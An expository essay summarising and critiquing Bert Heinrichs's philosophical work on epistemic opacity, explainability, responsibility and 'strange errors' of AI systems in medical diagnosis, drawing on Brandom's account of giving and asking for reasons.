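# Bert Heinrichs on explainability and opacity in AI systems

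## Who Bert Heinrichs is and what he means by opacity

Bert Heinrichs is a philosopher who works on applied ethics and, since 2019, on the ethics of artificial intelligence. He is professor of ethics and applied ethics at the University of Bonn and leads the research group "Neuroethics and Ethics of AI" at Forschungszentrum Jülich, a large German research centre. The University of Bonn's staff page, *Prof. Dr. Bert Heinrichs*, lists both posts. The Jülich group combines philosophical and empirical methods. One of its projects, "Beyond mere performance", is an ethical framework for AI in neuromedicine, according to Forschungszentrum Jülich's *Neuroethics and Ethics in AI*.

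Most of Heinrichs's papers on AI are co-written, and most address whether people may rely on a system whose workings they cannot follow. In *Your evidence?* (2020), he and the neuroscientist Simon Eickhoff asked this about medical diagnosis by machine learning, in which programs derive their rules from example data. He and Sebastian Knell wrote a 2021 article on whether AI systems take part in the human exchange of reasons. In 2022 he published a solo article on discrimination by automated decisions, and Patil and Heinrichs proposed in *Verifiability as a Complement to AI Explainability* that a system should also predict facts its users can check. *Learning to Live with Strange Error* (Rathkopf and Heinrichs, 2023) discusses machine mistakes unlike those a human judge would make. Heinrichs published a joint commentary on accuracy and explanation in 2024 and a solo chapter on kinds of decision-makers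 in 2025.

### Epistemic opacity

The philosopher of science Paul Humphreys gave the term its standard definition in a 2009 article on computer simulation. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all the elements of the process that bear on its result. Humphreys also defined a stronger form, in which a process is *essentially* opaque to someone whose nature makes it impossible to know all those elements. On the weaker definition, the same program can be opaque to a physician but not to its engineer, or opaque this year but not the next.

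Heinrichs and Eickhoff word it a little differently, saying that machine-learning algorithms contain relevant elements that a person "cannot (easily) access". The bracketed "easily" puts their notion between Humphreys' two, since the user cannot simply look these elements up but might still uncover them with enough effort. Heinrichs and Eickhoff recommend explainable AI, the research that tries to make the outputs or workings of AI systems understandable to people, and their definition leaves room for it.

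Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, defines opacity as the inability to survey the steps from a known input to a known and desirable output in time for the person who has to decide. By this definition, a system would be opaque to a radiologist with ten minutes for a scan even if engineers could trace its steps in a month. The usual accounts attribute opacity to a limitation of the person, such as missing technical skill or human nature itself. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, objects that some opacity does not come from the user's limits at all. If that is right, better training for doctors would remove only part of the problem.

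Heinrichs and Eickhoff link the recent worry about opacity to deep learning. In older methods, engineers typically chose the features, the measurable properties from which a program makes its prediction. A deep network has many layers, each of which turns the representation below it into a slightly more abstract one. Programmers choose the architecture and the measure of success, but training determines what the layers pick out, and the programmers cannot foresee the result. A large enough combination of conventional models can be just as hard to follow, however.

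### Interpreting a result and interpreting a model

Heinrichs and Eickhoff distinguish two ways of interpreting such a system. One is results interpretability, which means being able to say which aspects of the data led to a particular decision. They illustrate it with an ordinary consultation in which a doctor tells a patient that her heart is slightly enlarged for her age and that she has a history of moderate asthma, but that her general constitution is good. The doctor explains that experience shows this combination to be rather common in female patients and mostly harmless. Nothing needs to be done now, the doctor says, but she should have it checked again in six months.

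Model interpretability concerns the system as a whole: which features it uses, how it weights and combines them, and how this produces a decision.

An explanation of the result lets the doctor work the recommendation directly into her decision and tell the patient the reason for it. An understanding of the model is background knowledge that helps her judge whether a result is plausible at all and consider it alongside the clinical history, the laboratory values and her own examination. To extend their example, suppose a program flags the enlarged heart. If the doctor knows that the program reads only the scan, she knows that she has to take the asthma into account herself. If the program has already done so, she would be counting the asthma twice. An explanation of the single result might not show her whether the program had considered the asthma.

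The doctor in the heart example gives more than the definition requires. Besides listing the aspects of the data that mattered, she says how they relate to each other and appeals to experience with similar patients. Heinrichs and Eickhoff point out that saliency maps, pictures that highlight the parts of an input that most influenced an output, usually don't show how those parts contributed. A saliency map might therefore meet their definition of results interpretability and still explain much less than the doctor does.

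They also wrote that no existing model could give its reasons for an individual case in plain language, and that this would probably remain true for quite some time. The forecast was wrong about the language, since language models now write such paragraphs fluently. It is harder to ensure that the aspects a paragraph mentions really led to the decision. Crook, Schlüter and Speith (2023) call this property fidelity in *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*. In their example of an explanation that lacks it, a person is denied treatment because of a racial bias in the model, and the explanation hides the bias.

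### Does accuracy cost transparency?

How well people can understand a model depends heavily on its type. Heinrichs and Eickhoff rank the main types from most to least transparent, but acknowledge that the exact order is open to discussion.

Linear models come first. They multiply each feature by a fixed weight and add up the products,

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ,

so that anyone can read off what each feature contributed. Decision trees are at about the same level. They send a case through a series of splits, which a person can retrace, although a deep tree becomes laborious to inspect. Nearest-neighbour methods compare a new patient with the patients in the training data and assign the diagnosis that is most frequent among the most similar ones. A doctor can look at those neighbours, but it is often hard to see why they were the nearest when similarity runs over a great many measurements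 at once. Kernel regression is a weighted version of the same idea: potentially every training case contributes, in proportion to its similarity, so there is no short list of neighbours to look at. Ensembles fit many simple models to different parts of the data and merge their predictions. Each small model may be legible; the merged result hardly is. Deep networks come last, because their decisions arise from nonlinear interactions that often involve millions of parameters.

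Heinrichs and Eickhoff claim that the models that predict new cases most accurately generally give the least insight into the evidence for a prediction.

Heinrichs and Eickhoff add that the order holds only when the training sample is large enough for the model, not the data, to limit performance. This matters in medicine, where studies often have few patients. Brain imaging samples are small even by medical standards because every scan is expensive, which may be why simple models such as linear support vector machines have done well there. Small samples also make the evidence on accuracy less reliable. They note that reported accuracies in neuroimaging tend to fall as samples grow, which may mean that the earlier, smaller studies were too optimistic.

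*Quantifying performance of machine learning methods for neuroimaging data*, which compares regression methods on MRI data, fits the reservation fairly well. Several methods did well at most sample sizes when the effect to be predicted was large, but only the Elastic Net predicted small effects accurately, and only with samples above 400. The Elastic Net is a form of linear regression, which is at the transparent end of the ranking. The result only partly favors simple models, since random forests, an ensemble method, performed moderately well on small effects at every sample size.

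Other writers doubt that there is a trade-off. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should build models that are understandable from the start for high-stakes decisions. Her Rashomon set argument is that for almost any task, many different models perform nearly equally well, and a set that large will usually include a simple one. If the argument holds, a hospital that buys an opaque system gives up transparency without gaining performance.

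Crook and colleagues do not accept Rudin's view, but they do not treat the trade-off as a plain fact either. They object that Rudin has not shown that the set of good models is large in every field, or that a large set must contain a simple model. A decision tree, for example, stops being understandable once it is big enough. A simple model may also exist without anyone finding it, since even finding an optimal decision tree is NP-hard, which means that no known method is guaranteed to finish quickly. Their positive evidence is that researchers spent decades trying to hand-craft features for image recognition and language, but networks that learned their own features overtook this work. They think the most likely reason is that good performance in those fields depends on patterns too intricate for anyone to write down.

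Their claim is narrower than the one *Your evidence?* makes. They hold that, for some real-world tasks and a given amount of development time, more performance necessarily means less explainability. With more time, developers may improve both. The trade-off depends on the developers' expertise, the features in the data and the risks of the application. Heinrichs and Eickhoff describe a general tendency across types of model, which can be true without determining what a particular hospital has to give up.

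The trade-off between accuracy and opacity also depends on the kind of data. INSEAD Knowledge reports that simple trading rules worked well on very noisy financial data, but that an opaque model may sometimes be the only feasible option for images, audio and video, including image-based diagnosis. Brain scans, the case Heinrichs returns to most, are images, which favours deep networks, but they come in small samples, which favours simple models. The trade-off therefore probably has to be measured for each medical task, and the ranking alone does not show that a clinic must accept opacity in return for accuracy.

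Measuring the trade-off between explainability and performance would not settle which should take priority. Crook and colleagues suggest that explainability might matter more in court and performance more in medicine. Heinrichs and Eickhoff, by contrast, want regulators to require elements of explainable AI before approving a medical system. In *Prediction and explainability in AI* (2024), Raz, Heinrichs and colleagues find that there is no longer an agreed default, and that the competing positions partly reflect professions' claims to authority over the matter. They wrote the commentary in response to a suggestion that explainability is overrated because human experts cannot always explain themselves either.

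That last point is hard to deny, since a specialist who recognises a lesion at a glance often cannot state the grounds for it. *When the Algorithm Speaks First*, an article on clinicians who work with AI, accepts this but still finds that an opaque colleague differs from an opaque program, partly in how each can be questioned and held accountable. Heinrichs uses a theory about assertion to explain why this difference matters so much.

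### Giving and asking for reasons

The theory comes from two American philosophers, Wilfrid Sellars and Robert Brandom. Sellars held in 1956 that when we call someone's state knowledge, we are placing it among the things that person can justify, not describing it as we might describe their temperature. Brandom developed this into an account of giving and asking for reasons as a social practice, in which anyone who asserts something must be ready to back it up.

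Heinrichs and Knell illustrate the practice with a chat about the weather. Alice tells Bob that it will rain this afternoon, which commits her to giving reasons if asked. Bob asks, and she answers that she saw the forecast. He is not convinced, because the sky looks fine and forecasts are sometimes wrong. She concedes this and adds that the forecast showed a satellite picture with rain clouds moving fast toward them.

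Bob can now tell Carol that they should cancel the barbecue and, if she asks why, reply that Alice told him it would rain. He can do this without having seen the satellite picture, because he can refer Carol's doubts back to Alice. Alice doesn't need to know about the barbecue, because Bob himself sees that her claim conflicts with his plan and drops the plan.

When Alice makes her claim, she takes on a commitment and entitles others to hold her to it. She also entitles them to make the same claim themselves and to name her as their authority if a third person challenges it. Heinrichs and Knell leave open whether the duty to give reasons is a further commitment or already part of the first.

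This is why they follow Brandom in calling knowledge a social standing. When Bob treats Alice as someone who knows, he attributes a claim to her, regards her as entitled to it, and accepts it himself. These steps correspond roughly to belief, justification and truth in the traditional definition of knowledge as justified true belief. But the third step requires a second person who accepts the claim from his own point of view, so even a complete inspection of Alice's mind would not reveal it.

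Heinrichs and Knell set a demanding requirement for knowledge in this sense. A knower must have a true and justified belief and also be able to make the moves Alice makes. A dog that barks at a stranger before anyone in the house has noticed seems to know that someone is coming, and its owner may well lock the door because of the barking. Heinrichs and Knell reply that higher animals are in a borderland of the practice, because people draw conclusions from the barking but nobody seriously holds the dog to account for a false alarm. They thereby concede that people can reasonably act on a signal from something that cannot give reasons, and a defender of opaque but reliable AI could build on that concession.

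In the 2025 chapter summarised on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, Heinrichs sorts decision-makers by whether they report on their decisions and by how transparent they are, to observers or to themselves. He finds the deepest division between agents that take part in the exchange of reasons and agents that do not. Transparency alone does not enable a system to take part. A linear model cannot take on Alice's commitment any more than a deep network can, even though all its weights can be inspected. Its transparency does give the person using it something to say when Bob asks.

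## A Parkinson's prediction the doctor cannot explain

A patient who asks his doctor how she knows his diagnosis is in the same position as Bob. Heinrichs and Eickhoff took the title *Your evidence?* from a Harry Potter film, in which Harry accuses a classmate of cursing a student and, when a teacher asks for his evidence, answers that he just knows. A doctor who has only the output of an opaque program cannot give a much better answer. She can tell the patient that the diagnosis came from the program, but if he asks how the program reached it, she can only say that it did.

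Their main case is an algorithm that indicates a high risk of Parkinson's disease. The doctor also has the patient's MRI scans, laboratory results and clinical history, but in the difficult version of the case, none of these supports the prediction.

### Knowing without understanding

People ask for evidence partly to find out how much confidence a claim deserves, and a performance figure can help with that. But they also ask for evidence from people they already consider highly reliable. Heinrichs and Eickhoff think this is because they want to fit the claim with their other beliefs, which a confidence score does not help them do. The two concede that people also trust their own judgment over numbers even when this leads to worse results.

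To describe what is missing, Heinrichs and Eickhoff use the philosopher Christoph Kelp's 2015 proposal that understanding is well-connected knowledge. To understand something, a person has to know a number of truths about it and how they are related, so understanding comes in degrees. In Kelp's example, someone who knows that litmus paper touched acid and turned red understands less than someone who also knows that the acid caused the change.

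The doctor has a Parkinson's prediction (p₁), scans (p₂), laboratory results (p₃) and a clinical history (p₄). She can connect the last three. For example, the history might imply what the scans and laboratory results show (p₄ → p₂ and p₄ → p₃), and seeing this helps her understand all three better. She cannot connect the prediction to any of the other findings, even when they agree with it, because she does not know how they bear on it. Heinrichs and Eickhoff conclude that the program gives her knowledge at best, but no understanding.

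The gap matters most when the findings disagree. The doctor then wants to know whether the results really conflict or whether one interpretation can explain them all, and if they do conflict, which one is probably wrong. A colleague whose opinion contradicted the laboratory results could repeat it, soften it or add another observation. Most algorithms cannot respond in this way, and Heinrichs and Eickhoff call their output "take it or leave it".

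*When the Algorithm Speaks First* discusses an ethnographic study by Lebovitz and colleagues that found radiologists doing roughly that. In three departments of a teaching hospital, the output of AI tools regularly differed from the radiologists' own readings. In two of the departments, the radiologists either accepted the output without scrutiny or dismissed it. Only in the third did they work out how it related to what they saw. They could do this with chest CT because they could scroll through neighbouring slices, change the contrast and compare earlier scans, whereas a single X-ray of a hand gave them almost nothing further to check. The output came with no explanation in the third department either. The radiologists there could judge an unexplained mark because they could examine the thing it marked, but a doctor given a patient's risk of future Parkinson's may have nothing to examine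 yet.

Heinrichs and Eickhoff allow that a program's past reliability lets a doctor integrate its output in "a very weak sense", but they find it hard to see how she could weigh it against opposing results. Probability theory seems to offer a way. Suppose the other findings lead her to put the patient's risk at 2 percent. Suppose also that the program correctly classifies 85 percent of the people who will develop the disease and 85 percent of those who will not, which is near the top of the range that Heinrichs and Eickhoff report for brain-imaging diagnosis outside Alzheimer's disease. Of 1,000 such patients, 20 will develop Parkinson's, and the program flags 17 of them. It also flags 147 of the other 980. The risk for a flagged patient is therefore

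17 / (17 + 147) ≈ 10 percent.

The doctor has now weighed the prediction without understanding it. It raises the estimated risk of Parkinson's fivefold, but the patient will probably still not get the disease.

The calculation assumes that the program is as accurate for patients with unremarkable findings as for patients in general. That could easily be false, for example if the program uses the same scan the doctor has already considered. To check, she would have to know what the program uses, or someone would have to test it on patients whose other findings count against the disease. Only the first option requires any model interpretability. Heinrichs and Eickhoff are therefore right that an overall accuracy figure is not enough to settle a conflict between findings, but it does not follow that only an explanation can settle it.

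They also concede that many patients do not want explanations. Most people who have a blood test are content to know why the doctor recommends it, and some would be annoyed if she explained the science. Yet even these patients would probably be irritated to learn that she had no idea how the test works or why the result matters for their disease, because they rely on her to understand it for them. Other patients do want to understand for themselves, and Heinrichs and Eickhoff cite European data protection law as a sign that this concern is widespread.

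The concession shifts the demand for understanding from the patient to the doctor, and arguably lowers it. A doctor can know how a blood test works without knowing why a particular sample gave the value it did. By the same standard, she might need a fair understanding of the program and its weaknesses, but not a separate explanation for every patient.

### Answering for a wrong diagnosis

Heinrichs and Eickhoff next suppose that a program gets a diagnosis wrong. It did very well in independent tests, but no system is right every time. The doctor prescribes drugs based on the diagnosis, but they do not work, and the patient's condition worsens rapidly. He comes back and accuses her of mistreatment.

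Normally the doctor would defend herself by going through the evidence behind her diagnosis. Other doctors would compare it with their own experience and established guidelines. If she had missed something obvious, they would call her grossly negligent. If no expert would have noticed the crucial point, they would probably clear her.

If the doctor relied on an opaque program, the reviewers cannot examine the evidence it used. They have its accuracy rate and perhaps an expert consensus against its diagnosis. Heinrichs and Eickhoff ask whether the program's diagnosis would then outweigh the experts and excuse the doctor. If it did, the program itself might have to take responsibility, which they consider highly problematic. Sparrow et al. (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, quote a 2019 assessment that most philosophers think present-day robots and AI agents do not meet the conditions of moral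 agency. The programmers are not necessarily at fault either, because training turned their program into something they could not foresee.

Heinrichs and Eickhoff conclude that nobody can assign responsibility any longer, "at least in the conventional way". They mention Andreas Matthias, who argued in 2004 that learning machines open a responsibility gap, and Sven Nyholm, who replied in 2018 that there is little room for such a gap because people and machines act together.

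The qualification about the conventional way matters because reviewers could still judge the doctor's decision to rely on the program. They could ask whether anyone had tested it on patients like hers, and what she did about findings that contradicted it. She would have a hard time defending herself if she prescribed strong drugs because of one unexplained number that contradicted the scans, the lab results and the patient's history. Blackman and Veerapen (2025) go further in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*. They compare opaque programs with clinical practice guidelines and dispute that a missing explanation compromises a doctor's due diligence at all.

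Heinrichs and Eickhoff trace both the problem of understanding and the problem of responsibility to the practice of giving and asking for reasons. The Parkinson's prediction looks like a claim in this practice, since the doctor could infer from it that the patient needs treatment. But the algorithm cannot take responsibility for the prediction, and its opacity prevents the doctor and the programmer from doing so. They therefore call the output an inferential vagrant. If the patient doubts the prediction, the doctor cannot refer those doubts to anyone, as Bob could refer Carol's doubts about the rain to Alice.

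A manufacturer could at least answer for the program's accuracy across many patients. Heinrichs and Eickhoff accept that people can handle an output responsibly when they know how reliable the program is, but they think this is no longer enough once other results contradict the output. The name therefore fits best in the difficult version of the Parkinson's case.

They write that it would be disproportionate to give up machine learning in medicine or stop developing it. They expect such systems to become highly reliable for various tasks and think it would be unreasonable not to use them. But the systems will not replace doctors. A doctor should treat their results like those of laboratory tests today, as quantitative findings to weigh together with other findings and her own examination. For a patient with suspected Parkinson's, she might receive a sheet with the probabilities of Parkinson's,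 depression, Alzheimer's and other disorders that the program derived from the MRI scan, along with its accuracy in good evaluation studies.

Heinrichs and Eickhoff argue that regulators should require elements of explainable AI before approval, though they admit it will be hard to say how much is enough. They also call for studies of which kinds of opacity people accept. They suspect that this depends on the stakes, so a patient may accept a computer's diagnosis more readily if it means a pill every morning than if it means extensive surgery.

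Their text is not entirely clear about how strict the requirement is. In one passage, opaque outputs are incompatible with the exchange of reasons only if they go beyond the status of laboratory tests. In another, a doctor can integrate an output as she would a laboratory test only if it is interpretable. The demand on regulators fits the second, stricter reading.

### A tool unlike a thermometer

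Heinrichs and Knell reached a similar position in 2021 by asking what kind of thing an AI system is. Its outputs look like claims to knowledge. For example, when an online shop recommends a book, the customer can infer from this that a friend with similar taste would enjoy it too. The customer could ask a bookseller for details or come back later to discuss the book. The shop's program, however, cannot undertake a commitment to justify its recommendation, so Heinrichs and Knell classify it as a very sophisticated tool. They do not rule out that future systems will be able to undertake commitments.

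They compare such systems with a thermometer. People say a thermometer "says" it is 21.8 degrees without believing that it has asserted anything. It is more tempting to treat an AI system's output as an assertion because these systems are so complex and find patterns that people cannot.

Suppose a program indicates a disease of which the patient has shown no clinical sign. Heinrichs and Knell think the doctor should tell the patient and suggest a therapy if one exists. The program's output is evidence, like a temperature reading or heart sounds heard through a stethoscope, and does not by itself entitle her to make the diagnosis. Users are responsible for what they conclude with the help of a tool. The doctor can check a thermometer or a stethoscope, but she and hardly anyone else can check the program, except by looking at how often it was right in the past. If it is totally opaque, she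 cannot meet her commitment to give reasons. Heinrichs and Knell suggest that if doctors have to rely on a system blindly, it might be better not to treat it as a source of evidence.

That is stricter than the position Heinrichs took with Eickhoff, which gave reliability some weight. The thermometer comparison also supports a slightly different conclusion from the one they draw. They look to explainable AI for a remedy, but the thermometer's advantage in their example is that the doctor can check its reading. She could do that with a second thermometer, even if she had no idea how either worked.

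Heinrichs presented the tool view to a wider audience in March 2025, at a congress on AI held by the regional associations of North Rhine-Westphalia in Bonn. His slides, *KI im klinischen Alltag* ("AI in everyday clinical practice"; Heinrichs, 2025), define responsibility as a relation with four parts: someone is responsible for something, to someone, on the basis of certain norms. In medicine, he takes the norms from the four principles of avoiding harm, beneficence, respect for autonomy and justice. He contrasts AI as an agent with AI as a tool. On the tool view, users are responsible for how they use an application. Manufacturers may be responsible for malfunctions, and they must clearly describe what the application does and where its limits lie. Requiring such a description demands less than requiring an explanation of each result, and a manufacturer could provide one for a deep network.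 He ends with two open challenges: accuracy is not the same as efficiency, and it is unclear what becomes of patients' consent.

### Lithium and the expert's eye

The philosopher Alex John London objects that medicine has never met the standard that defenders of explainability set for AI. Doctors prescribed aspirin for a long time knowing only roughly how it works, and the mechanism of lithium is still poorly understood. *The Deception of Certainty* (Funer, 2022) reports that London argued in 2019 that such cases are the rule in modern medicine. Blackman and Veerapen quote passages in which he adds that careful testing is often more reliable than the theories meant to explain its results, and that preferring a less accurate model puts patients at risk.

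Blackman and Veerapen, who reviewed 34 publications on the question and found no consensus, also collect the replies. One is that the comparison with lithium fails because doctors know which factors they weighed when prescribing it. They would reconsider if, say, the clinical trials had included hardly anyone of the patient's age. Another is that drug trial results often carry over to other settings, while a model's performance can collapse at another hospital. A program for detecting diabetic eye disease outperformed specialists during training but could not grade many images from a hospital in Thailand because the lighting there was poor.

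Blackman and Veerapen are not persuaded. If developers disclose whose data a program was trained on, a doctor can compare her patient with those people, just as she can with the participants in a drug trial. An explanation can also sound sensible when the result is wrong. *Stop comparing spells*, a defence of mechanistic reasoning in medicine, disagrees with them, arguing that readable methods would have made several well-known failures predictable. In one, networks trained to detect pneumonia were recognising which hospital had taken the X-ray. The article also notes that most published COVID-19 prediction models failed when researchers tested them outside their original setting, so testing can expose this kind of fault too.

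London's examples are a strong objection to anyone who demands to know the mechanism. Heinrichs and Eickhoff instead demand that the doctor be able to relate a result to her other findings. She can usually do this with lithium, because she has diagnosed the patient's disorder herself and knows that the drug helps people who have it. But the Parkinson's prediction is itself the diagnosis, or part of it, and she cannot reach it from anything else she knows.

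An expert's intuition is a closer parallel, because it can also produce a diagnosis without stated reasons. Heinrichs and Eickhoff acknowledge that intuitions can be opaque and propose comparing how people react to them and to algorithms. *When the Algorithm Speaks First* points out that a colleague can answer questions and bear responsibility. It also finds that a radiologist's mistakes depend on that person's fatigue and blind spots, while a model tends to fail the same groups of patients in every hospital that uses it. This is a reason to be more careful with opaque programs than with opaque colleagues, though that care could consist of testing the program on each group.

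### When validation may be enough

Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, distinguishes two views of when a doctor may use the output of an opaque system. On the Validation View, she may use it if the system has passed the tests for safety and reliability that apply to drugs and medical devices. On the Explanation View, she must also have an explanation of why the system produced that output.

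Holm defends the Explanation View, but only for decisions that doctor and patient make together. In an example borrowed from Bjerring and Busch, an opaque system ranks the treatments for a woman with breast cancer and recommends removing both breasts. It lists the side effects, but the doctor cannot say why this treatment would work better than the others. Telling the woman that the system is very accurate does not seem enough for such a decision. Holm grants that validated accuracy may sometimes suffice when there is no shared decision to make.

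This defence gives patients' values more weight than Heinrichs and Eickhoff do. The woman may prefer a slightly less effective treatment that spares her the operation, and she needs to know the reasons for each option to choose between them. Holm's argument is much weaker for a patient who is happy to leave the choice to the doctor, but the argument from responsibility is not, because the doctor still has to answer for the decision. Funer holds that accuracy is often enough but that some medical decisions, perhaps most, also require transparency, because a doctor has to apply statistics about many people to one patient and be ready to justify how she did it.

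A requirement that varies with the decision seems more defensible than one that applies to every medical system. It would also fit Heinrichs and Eickhoff's suspicion that people accept more opacity when less is at stake.

### Systems that state reasons

Heinrichs and Knell wrote about programs that recommended products, played Go or classified images of skin, none of which could answer a follow-up question. Marchettoni (2025), in *There Are No Aliens in the Space of Reasons*, also relies on Brandom's theory, but argues that an AI system can take part in the exchange of reasons if it can give and ask for them. Marchettoni argues that the extreme complexity of deep neural networks does not prevent this, and that the debate about explainability therefore has to reopen.

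Like Brandom, Heinrichs and Knell leave the practice open to machines that can undertake commitments. The remaining dispute is over how to tell whether a machine can do so. Brandom considers the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation, quite appropriate. Heinrichs and Knell are sceptical, since much of conversation consists of greetings and compliments that nobody expects the speaker to justify.

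Language models now produce the plain-language reasons that Heinrichs and Eickhoff did not expect for quite some time, and people treat them as reasons, as Muhammad (2026) observes in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*. Muhammad tested whether a model stands by the reasons it gives. He treated its initial position as a set of commitments, then pushed it toward morally loaded vocabulary and told it to assume an empirical finding that contradicted one of its optimistic premises. The model remained coherent and could talk about revising its view, but it did not clearly take responsibility for withdrawing a claim. He concludes that the explanations of current language models are tools within the human exchange of reasons, and that the models are not yet unambiguously participants in it. *Commentary on LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons* argues for a similar conclusion, that the models conform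 to regularities in how people reason but do not respond to the norms behind them. Muhammad's two probes are thin evidence about language models in general, but they address the ability that Heinrichs and Knell consider decisive.

They do not show whether a model's stated reasons are the ones that produced its answer. Holm reports that critics have the same worry about explanations that a second program generates after a prediction. Holm replies that simplified scientific models, such as the ideal gas law, also misdescribe their objects but still explain them. But the gas law has passed many tests, and an explanation of a diagnosis would have to pass comparable ones.

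How much this matters to the doctor depends on what she does with the stated reasons. Suppose the program adds a paragraph to its Parkinson's prediction and mentions a subtle change that she had overlooked in the scan. If she looks again and sees the change, she has a reason of her own, which she can give to the patient and defend before other doctors, whether or not the change influenced the program. But if she wants to judge how far to trust the program, whether it did matters a great deal, because a convincing paragraph could hide the fact that the prediction came from something irrelevant, such as the make of the scanner. And if she looks again and cannot find the change, she has one more claim that she cannot connect to anything she knows.

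## Errors no person would make, and checks in place of explanations

In one experiment, researchers put a few small black and white rectangles on a stop sign, and a neural network trained to recognise road signs classified it as a 45 speed limit sign. Patil and Heinrichs take the case from a 2019 feature in *Nature*. They write that no child who knows road signs would make this mistake. Replying that the network rarely errs does not help, they argue, because a system should never make errors of this kind, and they compare using such systems to Russian roulette.

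Taken literally, that standard is too strict. Human drivers run stop signs too, and a city choosing between them and the network would want to know which causes fewer deaths. But people know roughly when drivers miss a sign, such as in fog or when a branch hides it, and someone can cut the branch. Hardly anyone would have thought to look out for rectangles. The doctor with the unexplained Parkinson's prediction has the same problem, because she knows neither why the program gave its answer nor what its wrong answers look like.

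### Strange errors

Rathkopf and Heinrichs call such mistakes strange errors and define them by two properties. An error is *subtle* if people would not notice the change in the input that caused it, or would consider the change irrelevant to the task. It is *radical* if the answer would strike people as radically wrong once they knew the truth. The stop sign case counts as subtle because a driver would ignore the rectangles, even though they were easy to see.

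Some strange errors come from adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered to make a classifier fail. In a famous case from 2014, a network classified a slightly altered photograph of a panda as a gibbon with 99% confidence. Others happen by accident. ImageNet-A, for example, is a collection of ordinary photographs that researchers picked by hand because networks get them radically wrong.

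Rathkopf and Heinrichs trace the strangeness to a difference in how people and machines rank possible answers. Someone who is unsure about an elephant might say "hippopotamus", because the two animals are alike. A network may rank the same labels differently, so its second-best answer can be one that no person would consider. Such errors require many possible answers. Their medical example is a program that chooses among hundreds of neurological disorders and diagnoses a brain tumour as meningitis. They doubt that a mistake can be radical when the only answers are "disease" and "no disease".

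They use strange errors to attack a common view about evidence. Suppose an oncologist finds a patient eligible for chemotherapy and a program finds her ineligible. The oncologist has been right in 950 of 1,000 cases and the program in 990. According to reliabilism, a belief is justified to the extent that the process behind it reliably produces true beliefs. On this view, the program's answer is better justified.

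Rathkopf and Heinrichs counter this with a thought experiment by Paul Humphreys, whose definition of opacity Heinrichs and Eickhoff had adapted. A man called Roger sorts photographs of cubes almost perfectly but occasionally calls a cube a hippopotamus. Anyone who saw this would start to doubt that even Roger's correct beliefs about cubes are well justified. Rathkopf and Heinrichs conclude that justification depends on the kind and size of the errors as well as their rate. People can usually ignore kind and size when they judge a human expert, because they make the same sorts of mistakes themselves and know what to expect. They don't have that background with a machine, so an error rate equal to the expert's does not give equal justification.

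A reliabilist could answer that the program's ten errors in 1,000 already include the strange ones, so each claim is still 99% likely to be true, however odd the errors are. The oncologist example doesn't rebut this, because eligibility is a yes-or-no question, and by their own account radical errors might not occur in those. The argument is more convincing about new conditions, because an error rate holds only for cases like those in the test. When Roger calls a cube a hippopotamus, he shows that he has been relying on something other than shape, which may be missing from the next batch of photographs.

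### What "trustworthy" could mean

The European Union's High-Level Expert Group on AI made trustworthiness the aim of its 2019 ethics guidelines but did not define the term. Rathkopf and Heinrichs argue that none of the available definitions makes trustworthiness a sensible aim.

Some philosophers hold that trusting people involves presuming they mean well, as when someone lends a friend a car. Others hold that trust encourages trust in return. Rathkopf and Heinrichs object that hardly anyone credits present-day AI with goodwill and that it cannot trust anybody back, so the aim of trustworthy AI is incoherent on these accounts. The philosopher Thi Nguyen's account does fit objects, because it says that to trust something is to stop questioning it. A climber trusts a rope in this way when she thinks only about her next move. People could treat AI systems like that, but Rathkopf and Heinrichs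 consider it irresponsible, especially with systems that sort people into categories and may reinforce existing biases. They also reject the remaining reading, on which "trustworthy" just means reliable enough to justify belief, because AI systems make strange errors.

Pepijn Al, in *(E)-Trust and Its Function*, also opposes applying trust to AI, but finds the usual argument, that AI lacks the characteristics trust requires, open to counterarguments. Some people feel trust toward AI systems, and people also trust animals and institutions, which are not human. Rathkopf and Heinrichs can accept the point about institutions, since they want citizens to be able to trust the system that regulates AI. They complain that the expert group conflates this with trust in the technology, although trusting a prison system is quite different from trusting a prisoner.

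Their case against the reliability reading is the weakest of the three. A defender of the guidelines could add an analysis of the kinds of error to the definition of trustworthiness, and little would then remain of their objection except the choice of word. They want careful study of how systems go wrong. They do not recommend distrust either, because they think it too would treat machines too much like people.

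### Managing errors nobody can foresee

Humphreys proposed accepting a model only if its answers never stray too far from the truth. If g is the function from the model's inputs to its answers, the rule is

distance(g(x), correct answer for x) ≤ δ for every input x,

where researchers derive the distances from their shared judgments of similarity and agree on the threshold δ. Rathkopf and Heinrichs like the idea but see two difficulties. Nobody can test every input, so nobody can know that a model obeys the rule. And if the rule did exclude many models, hospitals would have to give up some accurate but strange ones for others that make more mistakes of a familiar kind.

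They are more hopeful about a theory of machine-learning artifacts, which the philosopher Cameron Buckner has called for. It would identify the patterns in data that tend to produce strange errors, so that developers could anticipate particular kinds of error. HLRS's *The strangest error*, a blog post from the supercomputing centre in Stuttgart, replies that there can be no such theory. The argument relies on Nelson Goodman's new problem of induction. Something is "grue" if it is green and examined before a certain date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far supports "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, and the only reasons to prefer "green" are pragmatic. A trained network likewise settles on some of the many patterns that fit its data, and there is no reason to expect another method to predict exactly those. If developers eliminate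 one strange error, another will develop.

This objection seems to rule out prediction in every science, since Goodman's problem applies to all of them, yet meteorologists still forecast storms. HLRS also requires a theory that predicts exactly which artifacts will occur, whereas Rathkopf and Heinrichs could use one that predicts only which kinds are likely. The objection does count against a guarantee like Humphreys' rule, as Rathkopf and Heinrichs had already conceded.

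Without a theory, it is hard to say who is to blame for the harm. People are normally culpable only if they knew what their action would probably cause, or could have found out and didn't. Rathkopf and Heinrichs argue that engineers cannot foresee strange errors and have not neglected any inquiry that would have revealed them. The second claim goes too far, since researchers found such errors by searching for them when they built ImageNet-A, and a developer who never searched has neglected that kind of inquiry.

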